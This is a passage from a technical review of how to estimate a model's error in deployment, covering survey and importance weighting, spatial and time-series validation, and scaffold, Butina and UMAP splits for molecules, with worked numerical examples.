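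The unweighted estimates were too high in every setting for random forests, but only when x₂ was missing for linear models. Larger samples did not remove this bias. The weighted estimates were unbiased in every setting.

Hornung and colleagues suggest that the forests did badly where outcomes were large because such cases were sparse even after oversampling. A linear model with all its inputs fits a linear relation equally well everywhere, so its losses were only weakly related to the inclusion probabilities. When x₂ was missing, the model's errors grew with the outcome and the bias appeared. The weights corrected the bias for both learners without using any information about where the model was weak. Analysts seldom know beforehand whether a model's errors are related to the sampling, which is a good reason to use known weights routinely.

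Adetunji and Adetunji recalculated the results of an earlier benchmark with 6,000 simulated survey samples. With random folds and no allowance for the survey design, 95 per cent intervals for the loss contained the true value 30.2 per cent of the time. A procedure with weights, grouped folds and recalibrated probabilities raised this to 95.0 per cent on average, with a range of 91.4 to 97.4 per cent across scenarios. The procedure made all three changes at once, so the benchmark can't show how much the weights contributed.

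Survey weights do not always make much difference to accuracy. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a review, cites a study of rare outcomes in American health data in which five kinds of learning algorithm reached similar accuracy with and without the weights.

### Unknown sampling probabilities

Most data sets do not come from a designed survey, so nobody knows the inclusion probabilities. An analyst may still have the inputs of the cases the model will face, such as the age and diagnosis of every patient registered at a new clinic. Importance weighting compares the distribution of inputs in these cases with the distribution in the sample.

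It relies on the assumption of covariate shift, which means that the inputs are distributed differently in the sample and in use but the outcome depends on them in the same way. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each test loss by the density ratio

w(x) = p_use(x)/p_sample(x).

If patients over 80 are three times as common in use as in the sample, each of their losses counts three times. For the firms, the ratio of the share in use to the share in the sample is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for small ones and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for large ones. These ratios are the survey weights of 180 and 20 divided by 100, so they give the same estimate of 1.8.

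Let L(x) be the average loss on cases with inputs x. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same in the sample and in use, so

E_sample[w(x) L(x)] = ∫ [p_use(x)/p_sample(x)] L(x) p_sample(x) dx = ∫ L(x) p_use(x) dx = E_use[L(x)].

Sugiyama and colleagues proved that leave-one-out cross-validation with these weights gives an unbiased estimate of the error of a model trained on one fewer case. The result holds for any learner and loss function.

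In one experiment, they fitted straight lines to 150 points from a curve. The inputs in the sample were centred on 1 and those in use on 2. They used cross-validation to choose how strongly the fit should favour points resembling the cases in use, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average squared error on new cases was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. The best possible choice would have given 0.069.

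The gains on real data were modest. Sugiyama and colleagues tested weighted cross-validation on 14 data sets from five people who controlled a computer with their brain signals, which change between sessions. They had to estimate the ratios from unlabelled recordings. Choosing by weighted cross-validation gave a lower error than choosing by ordinary cross-validation on three data sets and the same error on the other 11.

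### Poor estimates of the density ratio

The proof assumes that the ratio is known and finite. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) estimates it by training a classifier to distinguish sample cases from cases in use. With equal numbers of both, the estimated ratio is the predicted probability that a case comes from use, divided by the predicted probability that it comes from the sample. A case with a 0.8 probability of coming from use gets a weight of 4.

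Small errors in the classifier can produce large errors in the weights when the two groups are easy to separate. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) describes how importance weights often consist of many small values and a few large ones. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) raises the problem that noise in the estimated weights adds to the noise already in cross-validation.

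Even exact weights can leave little usable data. In the experiment with straight lines, the standard deviation of the inputs was 0.5 in the sample and 0.25 in use. The formula for the effective sample size then gives only about 10 for a typical sample of 150.

Analysts can make the weights less extreme by capping them or raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Either change reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses using powers when fitting models, and notes that the best power depends on unknowns such as the severity of the shift and the accuracy of the estimated ratio. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that a correctly specified model may not need weights in training, but an unbiased estimate of its error in use generally requires them.

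For neural networks, Kaichao You and colleagues calculate the ratio from the features the network has learned instead of from the raw inputs. Networks trained to work in both settings tend to produce features that overlap more between the settings, so the weights vary less. The estimate remains unbiased only if the outcome depends on those features in the same way in both settings.

### Cases missing from the sample

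Weighting cannot make up for a kind of case that the sample lacks. If the survey had sampled 100 small firms and no large ones, every firm in it would have the same weight. The effective sample size would be 100, so an analyst who looked only at the weights would see nothing wrong, but the estimated loss would be 1 instead of 1.8. To find the gap, the analyst has to compare the sample's inputs with those of the cases in use.

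Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested a related method on cases missing from the sample. The method uses density ratios to construct prediction intervals that should contain the true outcome 95 per cent of the time, and it gives no finite interval when the weighted data cannot support one. In five engineering data sets, the cases in use lay wholly outside the sampled range. One task, for example, was to predict the strength of concrete older than any tested specimen. The method gave no finite interval for 98 per cent of the cases across these five data sets.

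In two other data sets, the inputs overlapped but their relation to the outcome had changed. One came from an air-quality sensor calibrated before December and used through the winter. The weights were finite and the method produced intervals, but its guarantee no longer applied. These experiments concern intervals, but weighted cross-validation has the same weakness because its proof also requires that relation to stay the same.

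### Weighting by inputs and distance

For a map, the weights also have to account for prediction distance. Brenning and Suesse's target-weighted cross-validation therefore uses three steps to weight each loss according to both the inputs and the distance.

1. Generate varied test tasks. The analyst uses buffered leave-one-out cross-validation, with a buffer radius that varies from task to task. Some tasks are then close to the training data and others far away. Brenning and Suesse suggest keeping at least about 80 per cent of the observations for training.
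2. Divide the prediction distance and each chosen input into a few classes, and calculate what share of the map falls into each class.
3. Find weights w_i that add up to 1 and give the test tasks the same shares. The estimated error is Σ w_i L_i.

The first step is necessary because weights cannot make up for distances that no fold has tested. For instance, weights would not help on the road with two clusters of stations, because no split could test most of the map's distances.

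The third step uses calibration weighting, also called raking, which survey statisticians developed to match samples to census totals. Suppose 60 of 100 test tasks are urban and near a station, 20 are urban and far, 10 are rural and near, and 10 are rural and far. The map is 20 per cent urban, and half of it is far from any station. Multiplying the urban weights by 0.25 and the rural ones by 4 corrects the urban share and gives the four groups total weights of 15, 5, 40 and 40. Far tasks now make up 45 per cent of the weight, so the next adjustment raises their weights and lowers those of the near tasks. This changes the urban share to 19.2 per cent, so the analyst repeats the two adjustments until both shares match the map.

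Raking avoids estimating a density ratio for every combination of inputs and distance. However, it matches the shares for each variable separately, so the weighted sample can still have the wrong proportion of places that are both rural and far from a station.

### A simulation with three sampling designs

Brenning and Suesse simulated an outcome on a square map. The outcome depended on a west-to-east gradient and a second input, and the noise variance rose fourfold from west to east. They drew 200 observations at random, in ten clusters, or with a preference for one end of the gradient, and repeated each setting 100 times. They fitted a random forest and regression-kriging, which combines a linear trend with spatial interpolation of what the trend leaves unexplained. They measured the true error on a grid of 10,000 points.

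Random folds and leave-one-out greatly underestimated the error under clustered and preferential sampling. Holding out spatial clusters tended to overestimate it, especially under random and preferential sampling. Distance matching and weighting by distance alone each removed the bias under clustered sampling, but neither was enough under preferential sampling, where the sample's mix of inputs also differed from the mix in use. Only buffered tasks with weights for both inputs and distance gave nearly unbiased estimates in all three designs and for both models. A second simulation, of imaginary species with 18 environmental inputs, gave similar results.

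Importance weights from a classifier did about as well as raking when Brenning and Suesse applied them to the same buffered tasks. The varied tasks and the choice of what to balance therefore seem to matter more than how the weights are calculated. The main test also favoured the method, because its simplest version balanced the gradient that determined both the preferential sampling and the noise. An analyst with real data has to guess which inputs determine these.

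Adding inputs to the weights as a precaution reduces the effective sample size. In the simulation of preferential sampling, it was 99 per cent of the number of tasks with weights for distance alone, 40 per cent after adding the gradient, and 19 per cent with four inputs in fine classes. The average error of the estimates did not get worse, but the weights became more extreme.

### Air pollution in Germany

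Brenning and Suesse then applied the method to a map of nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), a pollutant that comes largely from traffic. They used annual averages for 2018 from 503 monitoring stations to predict the concentration in every 2 km cell of Germany. Half the stations are in the most densely populated 2 per cent of the country.

The weighted estimates of the root-mean-square error were typically 15 to 35 per cent lower than the unweighted ones. Brenning and Suesse conclude that the unweighted estimates were too high, because concentrations are harder to predict in cities, where most of the stations are. In a linear model, the variance of the errors was three times as high in urban areas as in rural ones.

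A rough calculation supports the direction and size of the difference. If squared errors are three times as large in the densest 2 per cent of the map as in rural areas, the mean squared error is 2 times the rural value over the stations but 1.04 times over the map. The root-mean-square error is then 28 per cent lower over the map.

Nobody knows the true error of this map, however, because there was no independent random sample of cells to check it against. The effective sample size was 63, so a small number of stations largely determined the weighted estimate. Even with normally distributed errors, a root-mean-square error based on 63 cases has a standard error of about 9 per cent. The study is good evidence that the unweighted figures are too high for the country as a whole, but it cannot establish by how much.

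The weights also depend on what the map is for. Brenning and Suesse weighted every cell equally, which suits questions about Germany's land area. A health study that assigns a concentration to each resident would use urban cells far more often, so its deployment risk would be higher, and the plain average over stations might be closer to that risk.

### Stratified folds

Stratified cross-validation gives every fold about the same mix of classes as the whole sample. If 10 of 100 patients have a disease, each of five stratified folds contains two of them. With random assignment, a given fold of 20 has roughly a one in ten chance of containing none, and that fold then can't be used to measure how well the model detects ill patients. Stratification usually makes the estimate more stable.

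Survey statisticians often divide a population into strata, such as regions, and sample clusters within each. For every fold to represent every stratum, each stratum must have at least as many clusters as there are folds, and public data often have too few. Karim and Hossain could form at most two such folds in one of their surveys and none in another, where a stratum contained a single cluster. They recommend using as many stratified folds as the data allow, or else keeping clusters whole and ignoring the strata. If neither is possible, they would report that the error cannot be estimated this way rather than go back to random folds.

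Neither kind of stratification corrects a sample whose mix of cases differs from the mix in use. Suppose researchers recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and their model misclassifies 30 per cent of the ill and 10 per cent of the healthy. Stratified folds keep the equal mix, so cross-validation estimates an error of 20 per cent. In a screening programme where 5 per cent of people are ill, the error would be 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 10, or 11 per cent.

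The test cases can again be weighted, this time by class. Sugiyama and colleagues note that their method stays almost unbiased if P_use(y)/P_sample(y) replaces the ratio for the inputs, provided that both the ill and the healthy people in the study resemble their counterparts in the programme. The weights here are 0.1 for the ill and 1.9 for the healthy, which gives the correct 11 per cent. If the study recruited its patients from a hospital, their disease may be more advanced and easier to detect than in people who come for screening. The model would then miss more than 30 per cent of the ill people in the programme, and weighting by class would not reveal this.

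## Which period should be held out when the model will be used in the future?

A forecasting model will be used on cases that have not happened yet, so no sample contains them and reweighting the sample cannot supply them. The analyst therefore needs held-out data that can stand in for the future. The most recent period is usually the best substitute when conditions are changing. If conditions are stable, older periods work just as well and give a larger test set, and even random folds are valid for one class of models.

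### Correlation and drift are different problems

Values close together in time tend to be alike, as do values from neighbouring places. Suppose a daily measurement has a constant mean and a variance of 1, and the correlation between values d days apart is 0.9^d. The best linear forecast of tomorrow's value from today's has an expected squared error of 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. Splitting the days at random makes the task easier, because the training data usually include the days on either side of a held-out day. A model that knows the dates can interpolate between those two days, which reduces the expected squared error to 0.19/1.81, or about 0.10. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes in general terms how choosing test data at random turns forecasting into filling in missing values.

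The process behind this series never changes, so any stretch of it is equally good for testing. The expected error depends only on the time between the training data and the test day, and is 0.88 for a forecast ten days ahead.

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that generates the data, and it can occur without any correlation between records. If the clinics replaced their blood analyser last year, a test on older records may be misleading because those records may not resemble future ones. A buffer between the training and test data addresses correlation but not this problem. Hornung and colleagues distinguish drift in the inputs alone, drift in the relation between inputs and outcome, and drift in both. Each kind can be abrupt, continuous or recurring.

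### Last-block holdout and rolling validation

In last-block holdout, also known as out-of-sample validation, the analyst trains on the data before a cut-off date and tests on the data after it. To estimate the error for patients who have yet to register, the clinics could train on the records from their first five years and test on patients who first registered in the sixth.

Rolling validation, also called prequential validation or time-series cross-validation, repeats such a test at successive dates. With ten months of data, the analyst trains on month 1 and tests on month 2, then trains on months 1 and 2 and tests on month 3, and so on up to month 10. The estimate is the average error over the nine tests. The training window can expand, as it does here, or slide. With a sliding window of three months, the analyst always trains on the three months before the test month. One practical reason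 to keep the data in order is that many forecasting methods step through a series and have trouble with values missing from the middle (*Forecasting*, 2020).

The right size for the last block depends on the amount of data. Hornung and colleagues advise testing on only a small final portion of a large data set, because the newest data tend to be most like future data. A small data set needs a larger test portion, which leaves less training data and makes it end earlier. Both effects tend to make the estimated error too high.

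### A mean that rises steadily

Suppose the average outcome rises by 1 per period, from 1 in the first period to 10 in the tenth, and individual outcomes vary around it with a variance of 1. The model ignores time and predicts the average of its training data. Each period has many observations, so chance errors in that average are negligible. The final model trains on all ten periods and predicts 5.5. In period 11 the average outcome is 11, so the expected squared error is 1 + 5.5², or 31.25.

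| Method | Training periods | Test periods | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | All ten, mixed | All ten | 9.25 |
| Each period held out in turn | The other nine | All ten | 11.19 |
| Rolling validation, expanding window | All earlier periods | 2 to 10 | 11.67 |
| Last period held out | 1 to 9 | 10 | 26 |
| The final model in use | 1 to 10 | 11 | 31.25 |

Random folds give an estimate of 9.25 because the test cases come equally from all ten periods, whose averages have a mean squared difference of 8.25 from 5.5. Holding out whole periods raises the estimate only slightly, because most held-out periods have training data from both before and after them.

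Rolling validation always tests on later data, yet its estimate is little more than a third of the true error. After k periods, the training average is (k + 1)/2 below the next period's average, so the expected error is 1 + ((k + 1)/2)², which rises from 2 in the first round to 26 in the last. The estimate is too low because it includes early rounds, which test models trained on a short history, while the final model's training data reach back ten periods. An analyst could see the rise by looking at the nine errors in order, but not from their average alone.

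Even the error estimate from the last period is too low, because the average of periods 1 to 9 is 5 below period 10, while the average of periods 1 to 10 is 5.5 below period 11. Refitting on all ten periods still helps, because the model trained on periods 1 to 9 would have an error of 37 in period 11.

The result is different with a sliding window, where the model trains only on the latest three periods. Its predictions are always 2 too low, so its error is 5 in every round and in period 11. Rolling validation therefore estimates the error exactly, but only because the drift is steady and the final model uses the same window. If the analyst tested with a three-period window but trained the final model on all ten periods, the estimate of 5 would be less than a sixth of the true error.

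### Matching the delay before use

Training data often ends some time before the model is used. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within a year knows the full outcome only for loans that are at least a year old. Its test should therefore leave a one-year gap between the last training loan and the first test loan.

In the example of the rising mean, suppose the analyst trains the final model on periods 1 to 10 and uses it in period 12. The true error is 1 + 6.5², or 43.25. A matching test trains on periods 1 to 8, leaves out period 9 as a buffer and tests on period 10, which gives 31.25. This is closer to the true error than the 26 obtained without a buffer, but it is still too low because the tested model has two fewer periods of history.

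Hornung and colleagues recommend choosing the buffer according to how long the model will stay in use. They advise against estimating the error far into the future, where the distribution may change unpredictably. In *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, Camacho (2025) similarly recommends that, for processes that change over time, the gap between training and test data should equal the time the model is expected to run without an update. For time series in general, he recommends a gap long enough to avoid autocorrelation between the two sets.

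Under steady drift, Camacho's rule estimates the error near the end of the model's service, when the model performs worst. The deployment risk is the average error over the whole period of use. If the model serves in periods 11 and 12 without an update, that average is 37.25. The closest estimate from the tests above is the average of 26 and 31.25, or about 28.6, while the test with the buffer estimates the error in the second period only. As with distances on a map, the delays in the test should be distributed like the delays in use.

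### Hornung's simulation of ten seasons

Hornung and colleagues compared five estimators with the true future error on simulated data. The outcome at time t, which ran from 0 to 1, was

y = β₀(t) + 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ + noise,

and two further inputs had no effect. In the strongest version of the drift in the outcome, the intercept β₀ rose from 0 to 8 and the variance of the noise from 1 to 8, both in a straight line. The means of the three useful inputs could drift as well. As Hornung and colleagues explain in their supplement, they combined four strengths of each kind of drift with four sample sizes, from 100 to 3,000. That made 64 settings, each with 100 data sets.

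One study divided its time period into ten seasons, trained linear models and random forests on the first eight, and then measured the true error at five points between the end of season 8 and the end of season 10.

| Estimator | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random eight-fold cross-validation | Random seven eighths | The remaining eighth | Strongly optimistic in most settings with drift |
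| Rolling validation | All earlier seasons | The next season | Only slightly less optimistic; pessimistic with little or no drift |
| Rolling validation with a buffer | All earlier seasons except the latest | The season after the buffer | Much the same |
| Last season held out | Seasons 1 to 7 | Season 8 | Nearly unbiased for the time just after training, but variable |
| Last season held out, with a buffer | Seasons 1 to 6 | Season 8 | Often realistic for the start or middle of season 10, sometimes optimistic |

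Old test data would make even a perfect model look too accurate here. In the strongest version, the noise variance averages 3.8 over the eight observed seasons but reaches 7.3 by the end of season 9, and no model can have an expected squared error below the noise variance.

Random folds underestimated error except for linear models when only the inputs drifted. Those estimates were unbiased because the true relation was linear and the models could extend it to input values absent from the training data. Random forests cannot extrapolate this way, so random folds underestimated their error even when the relation between inputs and outcome stayed the same.

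Rolling validation was too pessimistic without drift because its early rounds train on so little data. On average, its training sets are half the size of the full sample. For example, if a model predicts the mean of a stable population with variance 1, and each of eight seasons supplies one observation, the final model has an expected error of 1 + 1/8, or 1.125. Rolling validation trains on one to seven observations and gives an average error of 1.37, which is 22 per cent too high. Starting the tests later reduces this bias but leaves fewer test cases.

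Holding out the last season gave noisy estimates, especially with small samples, but under drift they were still much closer to the true error than the other estimates, whose biases were larger than this noise. Hornung and colleagues therefore recommend holding out the last block when drift is present. The true error often rose quickly after season 8, so they also advise retraining frequently and repeating the test each time.

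The simulation covered only drift that continued at a steady rate. Hornung and colleagues expect the method to work for abrupt changes too, but how well it works depends on when the change happens. Suppose the mean is 0 for seven seasons and jumps to 8 in the eighth, again with a noise variance of 1. Holding out the eighth season gives an error of 65. The final model is trained on all eight seasons and predicts 1, so if the mean stays at 8, its error in the ninth season is 50. If the jump comes after the data end, no split of the data can show its effect on the error.

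### When random folds are valid for a time series

An autoregressive model predicts each value of a series from the p values before it. The analyst turns the series into a table in which row t has the inputs y_{t−p}, …, y_{t−1} and the outcome y_t, and assigns the rows to folds at random. The rows overlap because each outcome is also an input in later rows.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that random folds can still be valid for such models. The main condition is that the model's errors are uncorrelated. If the p inputs contain all the past information that helps predict y_t, then y_t is a function of those inputs plus new noise, and the noise in neighbouring rows gives no information about the noise in the held-out row.

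In the daily series from the start of this section, each value equals 0.9 times the previous one plus noise with a variance of 0.19. A model whose only input is the previous day's value has an error of about 0.19 both under random folds and in use. The interpolating model reached 0.10 only because it also used the following day's value, which a forecaster does not have.

The series must also be stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and correlations stay the same over time, and the model must have no inputs other than the series' own past. Including too many past values does little harm to the validity of the test. *lassopack* (2019), which describes software for the statistics package Stata, notes that an overfitted autoregressive model still has uncorrelated errors if it has no other serious flaws.

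A model that uses too few past values as inputs can have correlated errors. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) warns that ordinary cross-validation fails when misspecification leaves the errors correlated. Neighbouring rows then have similar errors, and in a slowly changing series they also have similar inputs, so a flexible learner can partly predict the held-out row's error from the rows beside it.

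An analyst can check for this with an R function documented in *CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman. The function cross-validates an autoregressive model and applies the Ljung–Box test for correlation between successive errors. According to the help text in Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, a significant result means that the cross-validated error may be too low and should not be used. The check is meant for purely autoregressive models. If the date is among the inputs, a model may interpolate so well that its errors look uncorrelated, as happened with the forest maps of Ploton and colleagues.

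A recent paper disputes part of the theory. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that some bias generally remains even if every error has an average of zero given all the earlier ones. He writes the expected leave-one-out estimate, averaged over the observations, as

σ² + E(μ_i − μ̃_i)² − 2E(μ̃_i ε_i).

Here μ_i is the true conditional mean of observation i, μ̃_i is the prediction made without that observation, and ε_i is its noise, with variance σ². Together, the first two terms are the quantity the analyst wants. The third is a covariance between the prediction and the noise, the same kind of term that Rabinowicz and Rosset correct for.

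In a time series, leaving out row i does not remove its noise, ε_i, from the training data. The noise is part of y_i, which is the input of row i + 1 and influences every later value. The fitted coefficient therefore depends on ε_i, and the covariance is generally not zero. The last observation is the only exception, because no rows follow it. The bias can differ between models, so it can change which one has the lowest estimated error.

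Lusompa also notes that the bias disappears as the series grows, but he does not measure how large it is in short series. His result therefore rules out an exact guarantee for random folds, though they may still work as an approximation. Bergmeir and colleagues found that random folds compared favourably, on simulated series, with last-block holdout and with a method that removes the neighbours of each test observation. Those series had only 200 values, which suggests that the bias is often small in practice.

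### Blocks and gaps

Lusompa suggests block methods for analysts concerned about the bias. Schnaubelt (2019) describes how these methods developed in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*. Burman and colleagues introduced h-block cross-validation in 1994. It is buffered leave-one-out in time, with a buffer of h observations on either side. Racine showed in 2000 that this method is not guaranteed to find the best model even with unlimited data. He proposed hv-block cross-validation, which tests on a run of 2v + 1 consecutive observations and also removes h on either side. A version that takes less computation divides the series into k consecutive blocks and puts a buffer around each.

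The usual advice is to make the buffer h large enough that observations more than h apart are independent. This is reasonable for an autoregressive model, because a test row still has yesterday's value as an input, whatever the analyst removes from training. The buffer removes only a few training rows.

Removing the days around the test day can be far too strict for a model that interpolates between dates. In the daily series, removing one day on either side raises that model's expected error from 0.10 to 0.21, close to the 0.19 expected for a next-day forecast. Removing 30 days on either side raises it to almost 1, more than five times the next-day forecast's error. Wadoux and colleagues' objection to wide buffers on maps applies here too.

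Blocks also use later data to predict earlier data. This is harmless in a stationary series, but under drift it has the same fault as random folds, as the value of 11.19 in the rising-mean example illustrates.

### Comparisons on many series

Schnaubelt tested eight validation schemes on autoregressive series whose properties changed slowly. Each series had 10,000 values. He used the first 8,000 for training and validation and the last 2,000 to measure the true error. He repeated each setting 1,000 times. The table gives results for linear regression. The error is the share of variance the model leaves unexplained, and each figure is the mean squared difference between the estimated and true errors, multiplied by 100.

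| Change in the series | Random folds | Blocks | Rolling, expanding window | Last 10 per cent held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
| Mean wanders at random | 2.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Dependence on past values weakens steadily | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Dependence on past values wanders at random | 2.61 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| Dependence on past values rises and falls in cycles | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

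Random folds gave the most accurate estimates for the unchanging series, as the work of Bergmeir and colleagues would suggest. When the mean wandered, they underestimated the unexplained share of variance by almost 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 2.5 points for blocks and 0.3 for holding out the last 10 per cent. Adding buffers to the blocks made almost no difference. The buffers were only five values wide, compared with 800 for each block, and the models already had all the past values they needed as inputs.

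To explain the differences, Schnaubelt derived an approximation for a model with one past value as its input. Apart from a small correction for changes within the training period, the share of variance it explains in the test period is

φ_test² − (φ_test − φ_train)² − (1 − φ_train²)/n,

where φ is the correlation between successive values in each period and n is the number of training values. The second term is the cost of drift, which usually grows with the time between training and testing. The third is the cost of limited training data. If the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.5, drift reduces the explained share by 0.01, as much as limited data do when n is 64. With thousands of values, the smaller training sets of rolling validation therefore matter little, while a test at the wrong time can matter a great deal.

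Cross-validation worked better on the cyclical series because their older stretches resembled the future as much as the latest one did. A single recent block may cover only one phase of a cycle. For example, a shop that holds out December to test a model of daily sales will learn little about how well the model predicts sales in July.

Schnaubelt found a similar pattern in the daily prices of large American companies from 1990 to 2015. Random folds gave the worst estimates, and methods that tested only on later data gave the best. The difference was about 10 per cent of the estimated error.

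Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, criticize the earlier simulations that favoured cross-validation. Those studies averaged cross-validation over many folds but tested last-block holdout only once, and their series were stationary and mostly artificial. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore added repeated holdout, in which they pick a random date, train on the 60 per cent of the series just before it, test on the 10 per cent just after it, and repeat this with other dates.

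One study compared 11 methods of estimating a forecasting model's error on 62 real time series. Each method made its estimate from the first 70 per cent of a series, and the rest was used to measure the true error. Repeated holdout had the best average rank. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while holdout and rolling validation tended to overestimate it. On the 31 series that a statistical test classed as non-stationary, holdout and repeated holdout did best, and cross-validation with random folds was among the worst.

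Random folds ranked first on the other 31 series, but this is weak evidence for choosing them over blocks. Blocks did better across all 62 series, and Cerqueira and colleagues cite a study of Twitter data in which random folds were significantly worse than blocks. For a stationary series, blocks are safer because they depend less on whether the model includes enough past values. For a series that may be drifting, holdout at several dates gives a steadier estimate than a single test. The analyst should also report the result for the latest date separately, because the average includes conditions that may no longer hold.

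## How should folds be built when the model will meet new molecules, materials or kinds of text?

A chemist who wants predictions for molecules that nobody has made yet often has no dates, locations or identifiers for deciding which cases count as new. Two molecules in a database may differ by a single atom or have almost nothing in common, so the analyst needs a measure of similarity to decide which ones to put in different folds. People who search for new materials or build text classifiers have the same problem.

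### From a similarity measure to folds

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a measure of similarity between cases.
2. Group similar cases into clusters.
3. Assign whole clusters to folds, as grouped cross-validation does with patients.
4. Compare the similarity between test and training cases with the similarity expected in use.

For molecules, the standard measure compares fingerprints. A Morgan fingerprint lists the small arrangements of atoms that a molecule contains. If two molecules have a and b of these features and share c of them, their Tanimoto similarity is

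c/(a + b − c).

Two molecules with 40 and 44 features, 28 of them shared, have a similarity of 28/56, or 0.5. Identical fingerprints score 1.

Butina clustering, a common choice for the second step, starts with the molecule that has the most neighbours above a chosen similarity. That molecule and its neighbours form the first cluster, and the algorithm repeats the process with the remaining molecules. For the third step, *KinDEL* (2024), which presents a data set for finding molecules that block enzymes called kinases, assigns the largest remaining cluster to whichever part of the data is smallest so far.

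The fourth step corresponds to distance matching on maps. It is needed because clustering makes the test harder, and the first three steps don't keep it from becoming harder than the intended use.

### Scaffold splits

Chemists often make many variants of one molecule by changing the atoms attached to its core. A scaffold split treats molecules with the same core as one group. The usual definition of the core, by Bemis and Murcko, keeps the rings and the links between them and removes the side chains.

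How much scaffold splits raise the estimated error depends on the property. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), switching from random to scaffold splits raised the root-mean-square error of models that use fingerprints by 38 per cent for solubility in water and 83 per cent for the energy released when a molecule dissolves, but only 4 per cent for lipophilicity, the tendency to dissolve in fat. The paper attributes the small increase to lipophilicity depending mostly on small groups of atoms, which recur on many different cores. The change was also small in *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026), where a random forest's AUC for activity against HIV fell from 0.854 to 0.832 and the ranking of the methods for selecting molecules hardly changed.

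A small drop in performance may mean that a model generalises well, or that the split barely separated the data. Scaffold splits often separate molecules poorly because two different scaffolds can be nearly the same. Benzene and pyridine are six-atom rings that differ in one atom, yet a scaffold split may put all molecules built on benzene in the training data and all those built on pyridine in the test data.

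Many scaffolds also occur in only one molecule. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) found 1,102 scaffolds among 2,039 molecules, and 843 of them occurred only once. Keeping molecules with the same scaffold together does not restrict which fold those 843 molecules go in, and they make up 41 per cent of the data. *KinDEL* does not use scaffold splits, for a similar reason. Its molecules have about 300,000 scaffolds, and the most common is plain benzene, which gives little information about the rest of the molecule.

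### Screening a library of unfamiliar molecules

In virtual screening, a model is used to search a vast library for a few molecules worth testing in the laboratory. Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2024), in *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance*, argued that scaffold splits are too easy a test for this use. They used 60 data sets from the US National Cancer Institute, each recording how strongly about 30,000 to 50,000 molecules inhibit the growth of one line of cancer cells. They tried scaffold splits, Butina clusters and a method based on UMAP, an algorithm designed to compress fingerprints into a few dimensions while keeping similar molecules close together. For the UMAP method, they divided the compressed data into seven clusters and held out each in turn.

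The main measure was the hit rate, the share of molecules predicted to be active that really were. In one run on a single cell line, linear regression and a random forest both had a hit rate of about 80 per cent with the scaffold split and zero with the UMAP split. A neural network first trained on 20 million unlabelled molecules still reached 11.9 per cent with the UMAP split.

The zeros are less dramatic than they look, because the study counted a molecule as a predicted hit if its predicted potency passed a fixed threshold, which Guo and colleagues later noted often selects too many or too few molecules. In a larger study, *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* (2025), they instead took the 100 molecules with the highest predictions, and added random splits. For a line of breast cancer cells, the random forest's hit rate was 97 per cent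 with random folds and 43 per cent with UMAP clusters, while the neural network's fell from 94 to 67 per cent. Across the 60 data sets, the random forest looked best with random and Butina folds, but the neural network looked best with UMAP folds.

Pat Walters' blog post *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* (Practical Cheminformatics, 2024) compares the same four splits on solubility data. The table combines its results with the similarities that Guo and colleagues measured on the cancer data.

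| Split | Cancer data: mean similarity of a test molecule to its nearest training molecule | Solubility data: change in R² compared with random folds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.717 | – |
| Scaffold | 0.625 | −0.04 |
| Butina clusters | 0.417 | −0.05 |
| UMAP clusters | 0.375 | −0.11 |

On the solubility data, the difference between random and scaffold folds was too small to distinguish from chance.

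Walters agrees that scaffold splits are too optimistic but prefers Butina clusters. He objects that UMAP preserves only part of the similarity between molecules, and that its clusters differ greatly in size, which makes the scores more variable. The clusters in the cancer data ranged from 1,801 to 7,620 molecules. In a comment under the post, Ballester's group replied that UMAP had produced better clusters than Butina's method on their data.

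Neither point shows which split gives the right hit rate. Guo and colleagues call a split realistic if its test molecules differ from the training data as much as the molecules in a screening library do. They support this with a plot in which 30 million library molecules spread far beyond the cancer data. The plot is strong evidence against random folds, but they don't report an average similarity between the library and the training data that could be compared with the 0.375. They cite a benchmark by Tossou and colleagues that matches those distances directly.

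The comment under the blog post also mentions unpublished laboratory tests on two other cell lines, where the hit rate was lower than estimated with the UMAP split. If that result is confirmed, the UMAP split was too easy for this use, even though it was the hardest of the four.

### Improving molecules within a project

Once a company has a promising molecule, its chemists make variants, test them, and design the next variants from the results, so many new molecules resemble earlier ones. The natural test is to train the model on a project's early molecules and predict its later ones.

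Sheridan (2013) found that such time splits estimated the R² of predictions for future molecules more accurately than random splits, which were too optimistic, or splits that held out whole classes of molecules, which were too pessimistic. He recommended using time splits alongside random ones.

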